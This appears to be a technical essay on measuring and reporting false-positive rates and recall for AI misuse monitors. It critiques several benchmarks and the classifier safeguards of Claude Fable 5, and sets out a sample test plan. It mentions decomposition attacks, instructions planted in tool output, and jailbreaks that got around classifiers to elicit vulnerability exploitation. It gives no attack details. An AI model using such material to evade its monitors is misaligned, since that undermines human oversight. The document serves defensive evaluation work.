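The operator should apply this rule to the conversations just above the threshold, not to the average flag, because the highest scores raise the average. The best threshold is the score that is (1 − π)/π × C/L times as likely for misuse as for benign traffic. NIST's cost function for speaker recognition uses the same weighting of misses and false alarms.

Detector A from the first section shows how much the response matters. Suppose that 1 conversation in 100,000 is misuse and that acting on it prevents a loss of 10,000 units, whatever the response. The costs of acting wrongly are invented:

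| Response | Cost of acting wrongly | Act if the chance of misuse exceeds | Best FPR | Recall | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reroute the request | 1 | 0.01% | 0.6% | 72% | 0.1% |
| Ban the account | 1,000 | 9% | 1 in 250,000 | 35% | 47% |
| Report the person | 100,000 | 91% | 1 in 42 million | 19% | 99% |

For rerouting, the best FPR is about twelve times the 0.05% that developers report from live traffic. At 0.05%, about 54,000 fewer users per 10 million conversations would get a slightly worse answer, but 42 cases of misuse would get through instead of 28. With the harms weighted this way, the total loss would be about a quarter higher. Axelsson's worry that operators lose faith in their alarms doesn't apply, since no person has to read the flags. Anthropic accepted more false positives for a similar reason when it deliberately gave the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 a wide margin.

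The argument for a high FPR depends on how accurate its estimates are. If misuse were ten times rarer, the best FPR for rerouting would fall from 0.6% to about 0.055%, close to the published rates. False flags also affect some users more than others. A programmer may never notice one rerouted question, but a toxicologist whose questions the system reroutes every day has lost much of the service.

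The responses also differ in how much loss they prevent. Rerouting stops one answer, and the user can try again with different words. A ban stops later requests too, unless the user opens another account. A report could prevent a crime that no longer involves the model, but a mistaken report could lead police to investigate an innocent person. An operator can use all three responses with one detector by giving each its own threshold.

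The detector's score alone can't justify a report, though. By the rule of three, supporting an FPR of 1 in 42 million would take about 126 million independent benign conversations without a false flag, and the figure in the table depends entirely on the assumed shape of the score distribution. The operator needs evidence from outside the detector, such as a reviewer's reading of the whole account. A review takes only minutes, so the threshold for starting one can be far lower than the threshold for a report.

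Doctors follow the same order after a positive Galleri test. In PATHFINDER 2, most began by examining the part of the body that the test had indicated, and they reached a conclusion in a median of 48 days. Of 35,335 participants, 213 had an invasive procedure because of a positive result, and about 90% of those procedures were nonsurgical.

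## How AI monitors are reported and what a full report would contain

Most of the calculations so far start from a few numbers, such as how many benign cases a tester used and how many of them the detector flagged. Reports on AI monitors often omit these numbers, so readers have to reconstruct them from percentages or do without. Reporting standards in medicine and biometrics require them.

### What medicine and biometrics require

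The 2015 version of STARD, the guideline for reporting studies of diagnostic accuracy, is a checklist of 30 items. Authors should state how, where and when they recruited participants. They should name the reference standard, which is the examination that decides who has the disease, and give the test's cut-off and say whether they chose it in advance. They should also explain how they chose the sample size and how they handled unclear or missing results. A flow diagram should account for every participant, and a table should compare the test results with the true diagnoses. Authors should also describe how severe the disease was in the participants who had it and what other conditions the rest had. If Anthropic had followed these rules for its nuclear classifier, it would have stated the number of benign prompts, which readers now have to work out from three percentages.

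Under ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), a test conforms only if the tester plans, carries out and reports it according to six clauses, which run from planning and data collection to record keeping and reporting. The reporting clause covers the details of the test, summary statistics, each kind of error rate, and results broken down by the factors that affect performance. The standard excludes people who deliberately try to defeat the system, because a separate biometric standard covers them. A report on a misuse detector has to cover both users who try to defeat the detector and users who don't.

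The standard also has a failure-to-acquire rate, for attempts in which the system can't get a usable image or recording. AI monitors can fail in a similar way. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, describe a language-model monitor that used up its word limit on reasoning and never reached a score. Their software recorded each missing score as the lowest possible one, and the area under the ROC curve was 0.50, no better than guessing. With the reasoning switched off, the area rose to 0.97. A monitor that fails like this flags almost nothing, so its low false-positive rate is misleading unless the tester also reports how many cases it failed to score.

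### One list for AI monitors

The two standards reduce to eight items for a misuse detector:

| Item | What to print | Model in the older fields |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of counting | Whether a case is an exchange, a session or a user, and how soon a flag must come to count as a detection | Separate rates for single comparisons and whole transactions |
| Benign examples | Source, dates, number of cases, number of clusters and size of the largest | Recruitment of participants, test size |
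| Truth | Who or what labelled the cases, whether they saw the detector's verdict, how many cases stayed unclear | Reference standard |
| Threshold | The data used to set it, and whether the developer fixed it before the test | Cut-offs specified in advance |
| Errors | Counts of false flags, misses and unscored cases, with intervals | Table of results against diagnoses, failure-to-acquire rate |
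| Types of benign traffic | False flags and cases for each type | Other conditions among people without the disease |
| Types of attack | Recall for each type, including the worst | Severity of disease, separate error rates for each type of fake |
| PPV | The value at two or more stated prevalences | No direct counterpart |

The last item has no counterpart because a screening study that enrols the public can measure PPV directly, as the Galleri trial did, while someone testing an AI monitor has to calculate it.

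### Four evaluations held against the list

The benchmark from Pramod and colleagues at Oxford contains about 6,200 synthetic records of AI agents at work. In some, a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking steps (a decomposition attack). In others, an attacker has planted instructions in a tool's output. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) presents BELLS, a benchmark that compares specialized detectors with general language models asked whether a prompt is harmful. The table also includes Google's probes and Reflection AI's cyber probe.

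| | Pramod and colleagues | Mariaccia and colleagues | *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* | Alfano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Whole record of an agent's work | Single prompt | Prompt, sometimes with several turns | Session, and passage within it |
| Benign examples | 583 in the main set, 947 in the injection set | 330 | Four sets, including real user traffic | 3,454 sessions, plus coding sessions and security questions |
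| Truth | By construction; a language model marks where harm begins | GPT-4, with human review of unclear cases | By data set, each wholly benign or wholly attacks | Language model answering fixed policy questions |
| Threshold | Main results: set on the test records | Language models answer 0 or 1 | Set on separate validation data | Set on separate validation data |
| False positives | At most 10%, by choice of threshold | 0.0% to 18.9% | Combined with misses in a weighted error rate | 0.09% to 2.00% for the main probe's 1% setting |
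| By type of benign traffic | Ordinary records and refusals | Benign and borderline prompts | Four types | By source |
| By type of attack | Two | Three styles of disguise, 11 subjects | Five types | By source |

#### The Oxford benchmark

Pramod and colleagues compare monitors by their recall at an FPR of at most 10%, which is 200 times the 0.05% that Anthropic reports from live traffic. At a limit of 2%, five of the six main results for one model would disappear, because the monitors gave their top score to more than 2% of benign records. They also set aside 58 of the 583 benign records for calibration and tested on the other 525, so even a monitor that flagged none of those could not support a claimed FPR below 0.6%.

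The main results use thresholds chosen on those 525 test records, which the authors acknowledge is optimistic for some measures. In an appendix, they set the thresholds on the 58 calibration records instead. A threshold that flags six of 58 independent records can have a true FPR from about 4% to 19%. The resulting FPRs on the test records ranged from 1.3% to 13.0%. One monitor's recall fell from 86% to 54% because its new threshold was much too strict.

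The paper defines detection unusually carefully, crediting a monitor only if its first flag comes between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the step that completes the goal. The monitor with the highest recall on decomposition attacks in the main comparison flagged 95.6% of them, but only 16.6% in that window and nearly all the rest too early. Of 21 early flags that the authors read from three monitors, 18 concerned preparation, such as drafting a phishing email. An operator who wants to stop an attack at that stage would count those flags as successes.

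A similar question arises when the agent refuses. The benchmark includes altered copies of harmful records in which the agent declines at the first harmful step. With most models, monitors that judge the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these refusals at thresholds that flagged at most 10% of ordinary benign records. The benchmark counts these flags as false positives because the agent did no harm, but an operator looking for malicious users might count them as correct. Any report that gives an FPR therefore needs to define misuse.

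The published intervals may be too narrow because the authors' bootstrap resamples single records, which leaves out variation between tasks. The 947 benign injection records come from at most 97 user tasks, or about ten records per task. The authors plan to release every record and score, so others could repeat the analysis by task.

#### BELLS

Mariaccia and colleagues report an FPR of 0.0% ± 0.0% for a detector called LLM Guard. With 330 benign prompts, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.9%. GPT-4's rate of 1.5% would correspond to five false positives, with a Wilson interval from 0.6% to 3.5%. The published rate for DeepSeek V3 is 0.7%, which is impossible with 330 prompts because two false positives would give 0.6% and three would give 0.9%. The rate must come from a different number of prompts or from an average. Publishing the counts would show which.

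Breaking results down by type can also expose mistakes. In the main table, LLM Guard detects 79.9% of harmful prompts in general and 0.2% of disguised ones. But in a second table, which covers direct requests on 11 subjects, it detects between 0% and 3.3%. Another detector, Lakera, averages 66.5% over the 11 subjects, exactly the figure the main table gives for disguised prompts. The main table's two column headings appear to be swapped, which a reader could not have noticed from that table alone.

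The benchmark ranks detectors by a score that gives half its weight to the FPR and a quarter to each of the two detection rates. The score suits the benchmark's purpose of showing that general language models understand harmful requests better than the specialized products tested. But like balanced accuracy, it penalizes false positives too little to help an operator choose a detector for live traffic.

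The breakdown by subject has 30 harmful prompts in each category. GPT-4 caught all 30 about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 10%. The authors acknowledge that GPT-4 may have a slight advantage because it also helped to label the prompts. They rightly kept 330 borderline prompts as a separate category, since adding them to the benign set or dropping them would have changed the FPR without readers being able to tell.

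#### The two probe papers

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* has the most useful breakdown of the four. It reports false positives separately for ordinary requests, for short and multi-turn conversations that resemble attacks, and for long random traffic. It reports misses separately for short, multi-turn and long attacks, for known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), and for attacks from an automated red team. The test data also differ in kind from the data used to set the thresholds, so the results include some of the error caused by a change of population. The main comparison combines false positives and misses into one weighted error rate. Two detectors can have the same weighted rate but very different false-positive rates, so an operator with a fixed limit on false flags needs the separate rates.

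Alfano and colleagues come closest to reporting the full list, with fixed thresholds, several benign populations and a Wilson limit for the monitor that flagged nothing. But their abstract mixes two units, stating that the probe detects 93.1% of harmful passages when set to flag at most 5% of benign sessions. A reader who assumed that both figures referred to passages would greatly overestimate the probe's false-positive rate, since it flagged only 0.80% of the passages in benign sessions.

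Readers can calculate the PPV from these results. If one case in a thousand is misuse, a monitor with the Oxford benchmark's 10% FPR and a recall of 94% would have a PPV of 0.9%. At the same rate of misuse, GPT-4's results on BELLS would give a PPV of about 5%, or between 2% and 12% given the uncertainty in its FPR.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier fires, a less capable model answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic said the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests but triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

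That figure is a trigger rate, so, like the flag rates from live traffic, it gives only an upper limit on the share of sessions with a false positive. It can't be compared directly with the 0.05% that Anthropic's researchers reported for their newest classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, because those classifiers covered fewer subjects and their rate is per query, not per session. If triggers were independent, a 5% rate per session would correspond to 0.05% per exchange for sessions of 100 exchanges, and 0.5% for sessions of ten. The rate per exchange would be higher if triggers clustered in a few sessions.

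The average also hides large differences between users. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. A biology student would therefore have met the safeguards constantly, while many other users never saw them. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the weaker model, though the same question later got a normal answer. One such case proves that false positives occurred on very ordinary questions, but it can't be used to estimate how often.

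#### Why the margin was wide

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains why the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, so that a request must look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic calls these probably harmless requests a safety margin. For Fable 5, it made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch so that the classifiers would miss fewer harmful requests.

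The margin is also meant to protect against jailbreaks, many of which unlock only one narrow behaviour. If the classifiers block well beyond the dangerous requests, a weak jailbreak may unlock only something in the margin. Anthropic considers a method found by Amazon researchers to be a jailbreak of this kind. It led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one, but Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same. The company still trained a new classifier that blocks the method in over 99% of cases, and acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless coding and debugging requests.

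Anthropic also argues that a precise biology classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months, while a broad one let people use the model for everything else in the meantime. The argument is reasonable where a false flag only means a somewhat weaker answer and a miss could contribute to a biological weapon. A reader would need recall and FPR at both a narrow and a wide setting to judge whether the margin was the right width, but the announcements give neither measure. The nearest evidence on recall is an outside bug bounty in which over 1,000 hours of testing found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. If such discoveries came at a constant rate, the rule of three would still allow a rate as high as one every 330 hours or so.

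#### What a reduction of 85% means

In August, Anthropic reported that an update had reduced biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85% in its testing. The effect on an individual service depends on its starting rate. An 85% reduction would lower a biology fallback rate of 3% of sessions to 0.45%, and a rate of 0.3% to 0.045%. The total trigger rate also depends on the other classifiers, and the cybersecurity classifier had become stricter in the meantime.

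The 85% also combines harmless and harmful requests. Suppose 1,000 fallbacks included 20 cases of misuse. After the update, the remaining 150 could include all 20 or none. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but doesn't report the classifier's recall.

Part of the improvement came from Anthropic rewriting the classifier's policy to exempt more kinds of harmless use, then retraining the classifier on it. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model because they could serve harmless or harmful purposes. Anthropic defines a false positive as a trigger on content outside the policy, so rerouting an honest toxicologist's question counts as a correct decision, though it would be a false positive under a definition that counts every harmless request. Under Anthropic's definition,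 a developer can lower the false-positive rate simply by widening what the policy covers, without changing what users experience.

Anthropic has already published the categories that a fuller report would need. It divides cybersecurity requests into prohibited uses, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. The classifiers are supposed to block prohibited uses and high-risk dual use. They also block a large share of low-risk dual use as part of the safety margin. Any block of benign use, which includes debugging and fixing known flaws, is probably a false positive. Users and critics would learn much more from a separate trigger rate for each category than from one average over all sessions.

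### Reasons for withholding data

Developers have good reason not to publish test conversations, because real benign conversations belong to users. For Fable 5 and similar models, Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days, then deletes it in almost all cases, and it logs all human access. Gao likewise recommends access controls and minimal retention for monitoring logs. A test set drawn from such traffic is soon deleted, so no one can run next year's detector on it.

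Misuse cases raise a different concern, because a public collection of working attacks would help attackers. Mariaccia and colleagues withhold their full set for this reason and to stop developers from tuning their products to it, but they publish examples and give researchers access on request. Pramod and colleagues can plan a full release because their records are synthetic and start from attacks that were already public. However, synthetic benign examples may be easier to classify than real ones, as Anthropic found with its nuclear classifier.

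These reasons apply to the text of the conversations, but not to the number of benign sessions, the number of customers those sessions came from or the number of false flags. Publishing those counts wouldn't identify a user or show anyone how to carry out an attack. Recall by attack type is harder to publish, because naming the type with the lowest recall would tell attackers where to start. A developer can publish that recall and the number of attempts behind it without naming the type.

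An outside laboratory can also count the errors without publishing the data, as the FIDO Alliance's accredited laboratories do for login devices. Similar outside testing has begun for AI safeguards. Before Fable 5 returned, researchers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested its old and new classifiers. Anthropic reports that the researchers considered the safeguards extraordinarily strong, but gives no error rates from their tests.

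### A test plan for 1 in 10,000 sessions

Suppose a developer wants to claim that its detector flags at most 1 in 10,000 benign sessions on a chat service. The results in this example are invented.

#### Size and clusters

A test that allows no false flags would need only 30,000 independent benign sessions, but it is hard to pass. The developer therefore allows up to ten false flags, which requires 170,000 such sessions. A detector with an actual false-positive rate of about 1 in 21,000 then passes four times out of five.

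Sessions from one customer are related, so the developer needs more than 170,000. In a pilot study at a looser threshold, the correlation between two sessions from the same customer is 0.05. With at most 50 sessions per customer, the corrected cluster size is 11, and the design effect is

1 + (11 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.5.

The test therefore needs 255,000 sessions, and the permitted number of false flags rises to 15. Without the limit of 50, one customer with 5% of the traffic would raise the corrected cluster size above 600, so the developer tests customers that large separately.

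#### Threshold and labels

Before looking at any scores, the developer randomly assigns each customer to one of two groups. It runs the detector in shadow deployment, sets the threshold on 255,000 sessions drawn from the first group in one month, and tests that threshold on 255,000 sessions drawn from the second group in the following month. No customer appears in both samples, and the threshold is applied to sessions later than those used to set it, as it would be in use.

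Reviewers then read the 100 highest-scoring sessions of the first sample, shuffled among 100 others with the scores hidden. They set aside sessions that show misuse and count unclear cases as benign. The threshold is the score of the tenth-highest benign session, so the FPR on this sample is 0.0039%, well below the limit. Allowing for sampling error in both samples, the detector has roughly an 85% chance of passing.

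In the second sample, reviewers need to read only the flagged sessions and, again, some unflagged ones mixed in with them. If 1 session in 10,000 contains misuse, there may be about 30 flags. If customers' data must be deleted after 30 days, the reviewers finish within that time, and the developer keeps only the scores, the labels and a code for each customer.

#### Further samples

The large sample contains few sessions on sensitive subjects, so the developer adds 6,000 benign sessions about computer security, each from a different customer, and a similar set for chemistry and biology. To measure recall at the same fixed threshold, red-teamers make 300 independent attempts with each of eight types of attack. They also try to evade the detector while seeing its flags, and the developer reports those results separately.

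The developer writes all this down, with the formula for the upper limit, before the test starts. Under the STARD guidelines, authors similarly report where readers can find the study's protocol and registration. If the detector fails, the developer may retrain it or make the threshold stricter, but the next test needs new sessions, and the report should mention the failed test.

#### Analysis and the published sentence

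The detector produces 12 false flags in 255,000 sessions, a rate of 0.0047%. Dividing both numbers by the design effect gives 8 in 170,000. The Poisson distribution puts the one-sided 95% upper limit for 8 events at 14.4, so the limit on the FPR is

14.4 / 170,000 = 0.0085%, or about 1 in 11,800.

The developer also checks how much the result depends on the assumed clustering. The claim would still hold with a design effect of 2, which gives a limit of 0.0093%, but not with 2.5, which gives a limit just over 0.01%. If several of the 12 flags came from one customer, the developer should use the larger value.

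The developer may then publish this sentence:

> At a threshold fixed beforehand, the detector falsely flagged 12 of 255,000 sessions (0.0047%; upper 95% limit 0.0085%, allowing for related sessions). The sessions were drawn at random from one month of chat traffic, with at most 50 from each customer.

The other results belong directly beneath it:

| Result | Count | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| False flags, security sessions | 31 of 6,000 | 0.52% (95% interval 0.36% to 0.73%) |
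| Recall, worst type of attack | 183 of 300 | 61% (55% to 66%) |
| PPV if 1 session in 10,000 is misuse | calculated | 42% |
| PPV if 1 session in 100,000 is misuse | calculated | 7% |

The PPVs are conservative because they are calculated from the lowest recall and the upper limit on the FPR. The two FPRs also show that if security sessions make up 0.5% of benign traffic, they produce more than half of all false flags, so the developer knows to improve the detector on those sessions first.

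The claim applies to sessions and can't be restated as "1 in 10,000 users". If 0.0047% of sessions are falsely flagged, up to 0.9% of people who use the service 200 times a year would have at least one false flag that year.
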